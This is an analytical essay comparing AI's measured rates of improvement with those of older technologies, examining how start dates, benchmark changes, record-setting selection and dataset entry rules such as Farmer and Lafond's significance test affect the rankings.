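Chance could explain most of the variation between the postwar decades. Nordhaus's regression shows a highly significant acceleration in 1985, but regressions of this type can understate the uncertainty when shocks have lasting effects. Chance does not plausibly explain the change around 1945, from almost no progress in the previous 95 years to 0.45 a year.

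### Why measured rates can fall over longer intervals

In other fields, the measured rate of a process can depend heavily on the time span over which it is measured. In *Sediment Accumulation Rates and the Completeness of Stratigraphic Sections* (1981), the geologist Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 rates at which sediment builds up and found that the average rate fell as the time span got longer. Sediment tends to arrive in bursts, with pauses and erosion in between, and a longer span includes more of the pauses.

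In *Rates of Evolution* (1983), the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich found a similar pattern when he compared changes in animals' bodies over periods ranging from laboratory experiments to the fossil record. The archaeologist Charles Perreault found it in human technologies in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), and argued that recent cultural change looks especially fast partly because researchers measure it over shorter intervals. Culture still evolved faster than biology after he corrected for this, so the correction does not necessarily change which process ranks as faster.

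Researchers should check whether the same causes are present before applying the same correction to improvement rates. One cause is change with no lasting direction. In a random walk without drift, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. If a researcher divides the size of the change, ignoring its direction, by the number of years, the typical rate over a century will be about a third of the rate over a decade.

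Most technologies in the comparison sets drift strongly in one direction. If a technology has a true rate of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.10, its measured rate will average 0.10 over both a decade and a century, but the standard error will fall from about 0.03 for the decade to 0.01 for the century. Short records are therefore more likely to appear near either the top or the bottom of a list by luck.

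Another cause is a limited range. An animal species can double in size within a short time, but it can't keep doubling for millions of years. Some costs also stay within a limited range. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of coal has moved within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. If the price fell from its highest to its lowest in a decade, the rate would be 0.11. The same fall spread over 150 years would give a rate of 0.007. But a limited range can't explain fast technologies in general, because the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of trillions.

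Pauses are the cause that applies best to technology, at least to computing, where the years before 1945 lower the average much as gaps in sedimentation do. But a longer record can also raise a technology's rate. Solar modules improved by about 0.10 a year after 1980, according to Farmer and Lafond. The modules' prices in 1956 and 2013 give an average of 0.14, so the rate before 1980 must have been about 0.19. Since a longer record can either lower or raise the rate, no single formula can convert a century's rate into a decade's.

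### Do technologies slow down as they age?

AI's recent progress may also be faster than that of older technologies because AI is at an earlier stage. Many writers think technologies follow an S-curve, with progress that is slow at first, then rapid, and then slight as they approach a limit. *transcending moores law* (2009), an essay by an investor, applies this idea to individual technologies such as the CMOS transistor, the type used in most chips. It also argues that the long-term trend in computing continues while the technologies behind it change.

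The standard equation for an S-curve is the logistic, in which the improvement rate at any time is

r(1 − y/L),

where y is performance, L is its upper limit and r is the starting rate when the limit is far away. The improvement rate is highest at the beginning and falls from then on. Early progress only looks slow on an ordinary graph because the starting level is so low.

For example, suppose performance starts at 1, has a limit of 1,000, and initially improves at 0.50 a year. It reaches about 129 after ten years, 957 after twenty, and almost 1,000 after thirty. The average rates for the three decades are 0.49, 0.20 and 0.004, and the average for the whole record is 0.23. If AI followed the same curve and had completed only its first decade, it would appear to improve about twice as fast as an identical technology with a thirty-year record.

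Improvement has actually slowed in some technologies. Rieber notes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004. Growth in memory chip capacity slowed in stages. For about twenty years, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, a rate of 0.46. From 1998, capacity took two years to double, a rate of 0.35, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, a rate of 0.17.

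Progress in computing as a whole also seems to have slowed since Nordhaus's record ended. Cambridge's Bennett School (2023) estimates that computation is between 100 and 300 times cheaper than in 2000, depending on how quickly people adopted graphics chips. That is a rate of roughly 0.20 to 0.25 a year, compared with Nordhaus's 0.61 for 1995 to 2006. The two estimates use different data, so the real slowdown may be smaller. Even so, a slowdown is hard to reconcile with the ever-shorter doubling times in Nagy and colleagues' curve.

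Magee, who worked on several of the performance datasets, takes the opposite view. In the slides for *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (2008), he reports noisy exponential improvement in more than 40 long-term cases, at rates from about 1 to 45% a year. He thinks a technology's maturity has relatively little effect on its rate of improvement, because large differences between technologies are visible at the start and his broad performance measures show no limits so far.

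His best example is Moore's original data. A logistic curve fitted to those few points gives an upper limit below 10,000, but by 2008 the industry had reached about a billion, at least 100,000 times that limit.

*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found a similar problem with curves for the adoption of technologies. Standard methods tend to underestimate the final level, and the bias can remain even when 30% of the curve is visible. Adoption tends to level off because a market has a limited number of buyers, but this doesn't mean that performance must level off too. Failing to find a limit early also doesn't prove that there isn't one.

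Other studies support Magee's view to varying degrees. Koh and Magee found no clear saturation in their century-long records, even when one technology replaced another. Magee and colleagues found good exponential fits in all 28 of their performance domains, but an exponential can fit well even when the rate changes gradually. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, longer windows gave better forecasts, which also suggests that rates are fairly stable. But most of their series are too short to show whether a technology slows down after fifty years.

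The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as a technology. Koh and Magee's record for information storage runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. Each of these could follow an S-curve while the best available storage keeps improving at a steady rate. Rieber gives a similar example from processors, where the number of transistors per chip kept growing after clock speed stalled. The evidence supports lasting exponentials most strongly for broad functions like storage, and slowing most strongly for particular components and measures.

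A comparison of first decades therefore depends on whether AI is treated as a broad function or as one particular method. If AI is a broad function and such functions improve at steady rates, its first decade is as good a guide as any other and can fairly be compared with a later decade of another technology. If the AI trend belongs to one method that will run into limits, the fair comparison is with the early years of other methods, before they slowed. If functions tend to speed up, as computing did in the 1940s, a young technology's first decade would understate its later rate.

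### BOND's chart of first years

*Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the venture capital firm BOND, includes a chart meant to compare technologies at the same age. It plots the prices of electric power, computer memory and a 75-word ChatGPT response as percentages of their original prices, on a horizontal axis covering about 80 years. BOND presents the chart as evidence that AI's costs are falling faster than those of earlier technologies.

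The chart's title refers to years since launch, but according to a note, year 0 is the first year of available data, not necessarily the year the technology was introduced. For a technology like solar modules, the choice of starting year would make a large difference. At the pre-1980 rate of about 0.19, the price would fall to 16% of its starting level in ten years, but a record that began in 1980 would show it falling to only 37%. Solar's early progress would look slower than it was, and AI would look better by comparison. With computing, the error could go the other way, since a record that began in 1945 would leave out almost a century of slow progress.

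BOND's ChatGPT line is also very short, covering less than three years of prices, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over three years, random variation can easily hide a technology's underlying rate of improvement. If DRAM always improved at 0.45 a year with a volatility of 0.38, its price after three years would typically be 26% of the starting price, but the 95% range would be 7% to 94%. It is also unclear whether a 75-word response is a constant unit, because the quality of ChatGPT's answers has changed along with their price.

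BOND may still be right that AI's costs are falling faster than electricity's did. Nordhaus reports that the price of electricity fell by 6% a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction. At that rate, it would be at about 84% of its starting level after three years. The price of reaching a fixed AI benchmark score has been falling by a factor of at least five a year, which would leave it below 1% after the same period. No plausible choice of year 0 would reverse that order. But electricity was slow compared with the technologies near the top of the cost set, and BOND's chart includes only one of those, computer memory. The chart comes from an investor arguing that AI is improving unusually fast, and it compares AI with only two other technologies, which is too few to establish where AI ranks.

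## What AI's own record consists of

Researchers have built several series for AI, each for a different kind of progress, rather than a single record like the one for solar modules. The longest of those below covers 14 years and the shortest 18 months. Their rates run from 0.09 to almost 3 a year, partly because they measure different things and partly because of choices the researchers had to make.

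### Algorithmic efficiency in language models

The rate of 1.04 a year that earlier sections used for algorithmic efficiency goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and noted each one's size, its training data and its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They then fitted one equation to all the models:

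L = A/Nₑ^α + B/Dₑ^β, where Nₑ = N exp(a(t − t₀)) and Dₑ = D exp(b(t − t₀))

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, t is the year, and the other letters are constants. In this equation, a newer model performs like an older one with more adjustable values and more text. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate of a + b.

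Ho and colleagues inferred this rate from models that differ in size, data and design, whereas the rates in Farmer and Lafond's cost set are averages of yearly changes. Ho and colleagues' rate implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they point out that no comparison within their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

They published the paper in two versions with different numbers:

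| Version | Halving time | Rate | Interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 8.4 months | 0.99 | 0.58 to 1.85 (95%) |
| Conference version, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 1.36 | 0.74 to 2.52 (90%) |
| Conference version, many equations pooled | 7.5 months | 1.11 | 0.37 to 4.9 |

The conference version's abstract rounds the pooled result to 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The main text gives almost the same range but calls it a 95% interval, so it is unclear which level is right.

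The pooled interval is wide because it includes uncertainty about which equation to fit. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, including some in which better algorithms reduce only the model size needed or only the data needed. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in the interval, and a rate of 4.9 would mean a 130-fold improvement every year. The slow end, 0.37, is easier to believe and is only a third of the central estimate.

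### Estimates since 2024

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a problem that none of these intervals covers. The data don't capture all of an algorithm's quality, and developers may consider the unmeasured part when they decide how much computation to use. If they use more computation on designs they know to be good, the equation attributes some of the algorithm's gains to computation, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use more computation to make up for weak designs, the estimated rate is too high.

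In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the savings to the largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, a rate of 0.80 a year. But a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose savings grow with the size of the training run. The remaining gain is 2.6-fold, or 0.09 a year.

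On this evidence, algorithms improved quickly largely because developers kept increasing the computation they used, by about 4.1 times a year for notable models. A developer whose budget had stayed at its 2012 level would have gained far less. AI's rate of improvement could therefore drop if spending stopped growing. AI can still be ranked fairly against other technologies, because growth may drive their progress too. For instance, the experience curves that Lafond and colleagues tested link falling costs to cumulative production.

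Other estimates measure the cost of running a model rather than training it. *The Price of Progress* uses prices from April 2024 to October 2025. To separate the effect of better algorithms from those of price competition and cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, it was 3.22 times a year, a rate of 1.17.

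*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers the rate of algorithmic progress from growth in the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It estimates how much of that growth comes from extra training computation and attributes the rest to algorithms. The resulting rate of 1.27 is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, though this method also counts improvements made after the main training run.

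A more direct method, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to look for new models that match an older model's ability with less computation. This can give badly wrong results when the two models came out close together. The paper warns that if one model needs a fifth of the computation of another released a month earlier, a careless analysis could assume the same saving every month and find an improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about 244 million.

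The most recent compilation is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli needed a rate of improvement to judge whether AI research could speed itself up, and combined four estimates, including Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate for image classification.

| Source | Period | Rate | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 version | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 0.58 to 1.85 (95%) |
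| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classification | about a decade from 2012 | 0.92 | 0.33 to 2.08 (95%) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all gains | 2012–2023 | 0.80 | none |
| The same, gains that don't depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | none |
| *The Price of Progress*, GPQA Diamond | 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 0.43 to 1.91 (90%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | up to 2025 | 1.27 | 0.67 to 3.61 (95%) |
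| Tadepalli, weighted average of four | mixed | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 |

Tadepalli gave half the weight to the running-cost estimate of 1.17 and a sixth each to 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The average depends a lot on whether 0.09 is included, since dropping it would raise the result to 1.08.

Tadepalli's interval is also narrower than the range of the sources' central estimates. Its width is an average of the widths of the sources' own intervals and doesn't depend on how far apart those estimates are. As a result, the interval excludes 0.09, one of the four numbers used to calculate it.

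Most of the other estimates are between 0.8 and 1.4, so about 1 a year is a reasonable central figure for algorithmic efficiency while computation keeps growing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because several of them cover the same years and many of the same models.

### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series on what AI can do. It tracks the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

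In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with a new set of 228 and published growth rates for both:

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Rate | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | old | 196 days | 1.29 | 1.14 to 1.56 |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 days | 1.53 | 1.20 to 1.96 |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 days | 1.94 | 1.57 to 2.37 |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 days | 2.32 | none |
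| Since 2024 | new | 89 days | 2.86 | none |

The old series contains 33 models, of which 17 set a record when they came out. The new one contains 14, of which 11 set a record. METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so it used their old scores to estimate the trend for the whole period on the new tasks. That trend has the same doubling time of about 196 days.

Time horizons rise partly because developers use more training computation, so their growth rates are not efficiency rates. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better algorithms and other software. Counting only that share would reduce the rate of 1.94 to about 0.89.

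### Start dates and end dates

With the old tasks, METR's rate is 1.29 if the series starts in 2019 and 2.32 if it starts in 2024. An analyst can defend either date. Tadepalli, for example, uses the models since 2023 because that better matches when developers have used AI in research. But if an analyst picks a starting date because progress sped up then, the choice itself raises the rate.

The longer AI series have a similar problem. Ho and colleagues begin in 2012 to measure progress since the arrival of deep learning, the approach behind modern AI. As with Nordhaus's computing record, including earlier decades might have given a much lower rate.

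But an earlier start doesn't always lower the rate. Cottier and colleagues, whose price data go back to 2023 or earlier, found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues used data starting in 2024 and found a factor of 5 to 10. They think one reason is that their data miss the first stage of the technology, when prices may have dropped fastest. They also counted the full cost of running a test, including the extra text that newer models generate while working on an answer.

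The measured rate also depends on when the series ends. The Epoch AI dashboard puts growth in the performance per dollar of AI chips at 49% a year since 2023, a rate of 0.40. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, so a series ending then would have shown almost no improvement. It roughly doubled afterward as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Replaced benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Once models can do nearly all of them, the benchmark can't measure further progress, and researchers need a harder one. Few other technologies have this problem. A watt was the same unit in 1956 as in 2013, so nobody had to replace it as solar modules got cheaper.

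When METR changed its tasks, the rate since 2023 rose from 1.53 to 1.94, although most of the models were the same. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates at the start of the period and higher ones at the end made the trend steeper. METR considers the new tasks better overall but thinks they probably measure a slightly different trend.

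Models had nearly saturated the new tasks within a few months, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, but Understanding AI notes that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It relied on estimates for the rest.

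METR added the last point in its series, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the series can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

### Record-setting models

METR fits its trend only to models that beat every earlier one, as Triulzi and Magee did for their 30 performance domains. This makes sense for measuring the best available technology, but it can raise the measured rate of improvement. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell almost twice as fast for models that offered the best combination of price and score as for all models. Gundlach and colleagues don't conclude that the other models improved more slowly overall, because their developers may have been aiming for something else, such as speed.

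Measurement noise also biases the record upward. Suppose several models are equally good and each has a measured logarithm that is typically off by 0.30. The best of two will score 0.17 too high on average, and the best of ten will score 0.46 too high. If METR tested two such models in one year and ten two years later, the record would rise by 0.29, or about 0.15 a year, without any real progress. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all the models face the same tasks and so share some of their errors.

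The comparison between AI's record-setters and Triulzi and Magee's domains is fairly consistent, because both include only record-setting results. The comparison with Farmer and Lafond's cost series is less consistent, because those series include years in which costs rose.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

METR's rates are higher for later starting dates, which suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures:

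- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which means steady progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. (Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.) A third included a break in the trend if and where the data supported one, and the other five were smooth curves that bend upwards.

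To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, predicted the following six months and measured the error. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. This resembles Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting, but over months instead of decades.

For the first three measures, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress roughly two to three times as fast as before. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well, so the test is much stronger evidence for a speed-up than for any particular growth rate. Epoch AI reached the same general conclusions with each of four ways of preparing the data, one of which used the main releases of three companies instead of record-setters.

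WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. This may be because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but the index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated as much.

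Ho and colleagues looked for a change in how fast algorithmic efficiency improved by comparing the rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that their method could have missed a smaller one.

### What a break does to a short record

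When the rate of progress changes, analysts must choose between a long record that mixes two rates and a short record of the current one. Epoch AI updated its index in September 2026 and put progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models, based on 13 that set records, and 6 points a year for earlier models, based on 10. Over the whole period, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score rose by about 11 points a year, which is not close to either rate.

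(These figures can't go on a list of improvement rates, because a point on the index is not a percentage of anything. They do show how much the speed of progress depends on the period.)

AI's record is so short that moving its start or end by a few months changes the measured rate of improvement. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5, the index rose by 14.9 points a year. Starting three months later with o1, the next model to set a record, lowers the rate to 13.4. Extending the original period by twelve weeks to 1 September, when no model in Epoch AI's data had yet beaten Claude Fable 5, lowers the rate from 14.9 to 13.1. The same extension would hardly affect the rate over a forty-year record.

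If shocks last and volatility stays the same, cutting METR's record from almost seven years to the 2.7 years since GPT-4 makes the standard error 1.6 times as large. Starting the record at the beginning of 2024 makes the error 1.9 times as large. Both increases apply even if the analyst knows when the break happened. Nagy and colleagues' warning about breaks chosen after seeing the data also applies, although Epoch AI's date is less arbitrary than most because it matches a known technical change.

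A break also makes the current rate a weaker guide to the future. If AI's rate has changed by a factor of two or three within a few years, it could change again, in either direction. The rates in Farmer and Lafond's set are steadier.

### Is a tenfold longer task always ten times harder?

An improvement rate counts every doubling as equal. This is reasonable for prices, since halving a price always lets a buyer get twice as much for the same money. It is less obvious that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is as big a step for an AI as going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

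Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs to test METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. They allowed the relationship to curve, and estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs succeeded at it. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily for most task lengths but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

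Their model also predicted results better than METR's approach. They fitted it to some groups of tasks and tested it on the others, and its average errors were lower on all 12 of their measures. Most of the reduction in error came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

METR's trend since 2023 starts in this range. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes in November 2025. On a logarithmic scale, almost half of that growth came below 30 minutes. Some of the rapid rise in time horizons therefore reflects a modest gain in ability.

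Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes, and the rescaled results almost matched METR's original plot. METR's straight line may therefore represent ability well, even though it represents task length less accurately.

This is reassuring about the shape of the trend but doesn't help with ranking. Ability scores have no natural zero or unit, so nobody can say that one AI has twice the ability of another. Calculating a doubling time requires converting the scores into minutes, and that conversion is poor for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Difficulty also may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than those METR has now.

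### What the published intervals leave out

The intervals attached to AI's rates can look very precise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports these among its doubling times:

| Measure | Period | Data points | Doubling or halving time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading models | 2010–2024 | 47 | 5.3 months | 5.1 to 5.5 |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 2019–2025 | 32 | 6.8 months | 6.0 to 7.8 |
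| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 2016–2024 | 12 | 22.7 months | 18.6 to 29.2 |
| Smallest model to pass 60% on a general knowledge test | 2022–2024 | 5 | 3.3 months | 2.5 to 5.1 |

(Apart from training computation, which is an input, these correspond to improvement rates of 1.22, 0.37 and 2.52.)

O'Neill and colleagues fitted an ordinary straight line to the logarithms of each measure. The intervals from such a fit are too narrow if shocks last. The first row illustrates the problem by giving a doubling time to within about six days.

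Their selection of measures narrows the intervals further. They started with 298 fitted trends and kept those in which the line explained at least half of the variation and the interval was less than twice as wide as the doubling time. That left 158, and after a further check on data quality they chose 12 to publish. A measure that improved unevenly was likely to fail these tests, so readers see mainly the smooth trends.

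METR calculates its intervals differently, by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and test runs and recalculating the trend each time. The resulting interval shows how much the rate might change with a different set of similar tasks. The interval doesn't account for luck in which models companies released and when. That kind of yearly shock limits how precisely we can know other technologies' rates.

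The time people need for each task is uncertain too. An independent analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found a doubling time of about 4.3 months with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Its author warns that this interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timings for 29% of its tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

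Calculating an interval also means assuming that the analyst chose the right model. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) judged that more complex models were fairly unlikely to move its estimates outside the published intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's model later produced estimates outside those intervals for some AIs with short horizons. Of the series in this section, only the pooled estimate by Ho and colleagues includes uncertainty about the model. Its interval is more than three times as wide as the one in their first version.

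METR's estimate of the rate can change a lot with the start year and the set of tasks. Its 95% interval for 2019 to 2025 is 1.14 to 1.56. Starting in 2023 and switching to the new tasks gives 1.94, and starting in 2024 gives 2.86, both well above the interval.

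## Which technologies get into the datasets

AI's rank depends on the other technologies on the list, and those are a small and unusual group because technologies drop out at every step on the way into a dataset. Someone has to build the technology, sell it, measure it in a stable unit, keep records for years and publish them. A researcher then has to find the records and decide to include them.

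### From invention to published record

A technology that works can still be left out of a dataset because it performs too poorly. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, tracked the speed of mechanical transport, starting with a steam car of 1784 that went 6 to 8 miles an hour. He left out earlier steam cars because they were no faster than a comfortable walk. Ideas that nobody managed to build have no measurements to include.

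A cost record also requires buyers. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. By many measures, nobody built a larger one for forty years. Its owners apparently never filled its cargo holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. A single ship that lost money can't provide a series of yearly prices.

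There is good evidence that the cost data leave out commercial failures. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers 62 technologies from the Performance Curve Database, the main source of Farmer and Lafond's cost set. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and yearly production rarely fell by much. Many products lose their customers, so a representative database would include many whose production shrank.

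Other technologies are left out because nobody measured what improved. Grace's colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for the effect of penicillin on the treatment of syphilis. Penicillin doesn't seem to have cured a much larger share of the patients who took it than the previous drug did, but it was far less unpleasant. The natural measure would be the full burden of treatment, including expense and suffering, but they found no ready figures for that.

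Datasets include some technologies even though their units are unsuitable. Farmer and Lafond kept television sets, despite large changes in their quality, because removing every questionable series would have left them with little data.

Nagy and colleagues also required at least ten years of both price and production data, with no gaps. Most AI series would fail this rule because they are too short or aren't based on yearly prices and production.

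Even a long record can be used only if someone publishes it and a compiler finds it. Lafond and colleagues warn that the database they used consists of experience curves from published studies, not a representative sample of products. This limits how far their results apply to other technologies, though they knew of no better database. Researchers also have more reason to publish an experience curve when costs fell.

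Performance data can be even harder to find. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports that measuring improvement rates used to take a lot of work and was nearly impossible for some technologies.

### The compilers' rules

The main datasets have different entry rules:

| Compilers | Technologies | Where the records came from | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lienhard | 14 | Histories, a book of world records and earlier papers | Engineers wanted the improvement, and only ingenuity limited it |
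| Nagy and colleagues | 62 | Research articles, government reports and market research | Stable unit, with ten unbroken years of price and production data |
| Farmer and Lafond | 66, later 53 | Mostly the Performance Curve Database | Available data, no near-duplicates, then significant improvement |
| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | Farmer and Lafond's improving technologies | Production data available and production growing |
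| Triulzi and Magee | 30 | Scientific articles, magazines and industry reports | Long series from credible sources, using record-breaking values |

Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly by availability, so a single publication, the Boston Consulting Group's 1972 book, shaped much of the set. If its data had covered farm machinery instead of chemicals, a typical technology in the set might look quite different. Where two series described the same technology, Farmer and Lafond kept one, based on its length and quality.

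Strict inclusion rules can remove fast-improving technologies as well as slow ones. Lafond and colleagues dropped DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the cost set, because it lacked the production figures they needed to test experience curves. They also dropped electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

Lienhard's rules depend more on the compiler's judgement. He set five:

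- The technology must be too complex for a few inventions to complete it.
- The improvement must be measurable, and only human ingenuity and supporting technologies may limit it.
- Engineers must have been trying to improve the quantity for a good reason, not pursuing size for its own sake.
- A development that changes the basic character of a device counts as a replacement, which ends the record.
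- The record also ends when the technology is complete, meaning that inventors can no longer keep improving it.

He therefore rejected the longest bridges, the tallest buildings and the largest ships. He also rejected the depths reached by divers with breathing gear, because the human body limits them more than engineering does. Some of the rejected cases would have supported his argument, so he doesn't seem to have chosen the rules just to get the result he wanted.

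Still, the rule about completion raises some of Lienhard's rates. He found that the efficiency of steam power plants rose 2.5-fold every thirty years from 1742 to 1850, a rate of 0.031 a year. Efficiency then rose more slowly as engineers approached physical limits. In his figures, it went from 14.2% in 1843 to 26.8% in 1902, a rate of 0.011. Including those later decades would lower the overall rate to about 0.024.

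Lienhard concluded that a technology's rate of improvement doesn't change once it is established, but the same rule makes this conclusion partly circular. If a slowdown shows that a technology is complete, and completion ends the record, few slowdowns can appear in the data.

Benson and Magee studied 28 domains, which cover just over 10% of US patents. They explain that a suitable performance measure should include the factors that affect a buyer's decision, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports that Magee's group compiled 71 measures for the 28 domains, typically expressed per dollar or per unit of something else, such as volume. The rates of improvement were similar whichever denominator the group used, so the choice of denominator probably matters less than the choice of domains.

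Magee and colleagues also checked the quality of each trend, using R² and confidence intervals based on two statistical tests. All 28 domains passed. This could mean that steady exponential improvement is very common, or that technologies with erratic progress seldom have the kind of data the group sought.

Using only record-breaking values can also hide periods without progress. If a technology stops setting records, its series gains no new points and its measured rate doesn't change. For example, Triulzi and Magee's series for passenger aircraft ends in 1975 and gives a rate of 0.12. Twenty years without a new record would not change that rate, but would lower an average that ran to the present.

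### The 13 series that failed the test

These are the 13 series that Farmer and Lafond left out of their main analysis:

- **Energy:** nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, onshore gas pipelines, Brazilian ethanol and combined-cycle gas power
- **Chemicals:** carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite and one of two series for magnesium
- **Food and consumer goods:** American corn, refined cane sugar and free-standing gas ranges

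Their test gives the probability of an improvement at least as large as the one measured if the true rate were zero. They kept a series only if this probability was below 10%. The test is one-sided, so technologies whose costs clearly rose fail it, as do those with no trend. Nuclear electricity and crude oil were the only two whose measured costs rose.

Most of the other eleven had measured rates of 0.02 a year or less, and few of the technologies that passed were that slow. But volatility also mattered. Onshore gas pipelines and neoprene rubber both improved at 0.02 a year, over 14 and 13 observations respectively, but pipelines failed with a volatility of 0.14 while neoprene passed with 0.02. Brazilian ethanol failed with a measured rate of 0.05, and carbon black passed with 0.01.

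Removing the 13 series doesn't much change the median rate, which is about 0.07 for the 53 technologies that passed and about 0.06 for all 66. The series that never entered the set may matter more. Farmer and Lafond mention separate work on oil, coal, gas and more than a hundred minerals, all of which had flat prices. None changed by as much as a factor of ten in a century, so their long-run rates were below 0.023 in either direction. Extracting minerals involves technology, and if all these series had been included, most of the set would show little or no improvement.

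### How a significance test inflates the remaining rates

A significance test also makes the technologies that pass look faster, on average, than they are. A slow technology is more likely to pass if random shocks happened to raise its measured rate of improvement.

Suppose many technologies each have a true rate μ of 0.03, a volatility K of 0.10 and a record of eight yearly changes. By the formula for a random walk, the standard error s of each estimated rate is 0.10/√8, or 0.035. A one-sided 10% test accepts a rate only if it is at least 1.28 standard errors above zero, so the cutoff c is 0.045. Every technology that passes therefore has a measured rate at least 50% above its true rate.

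If the shocks follow a bell curve, the average measured rate of those that pass is the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with everything below the cutoff removed:

average = μ + s × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / s

Here a is the distance from the true rate to the cutoff, in standard errors. φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve below it. In this example a is 0.43, φ(a) is 0.363 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.333, so a third of the technologies pass the cutoff. Their average measured rate is 0.03 + 0.0354 × 1.09, or 0.069, more than twice the true rate.

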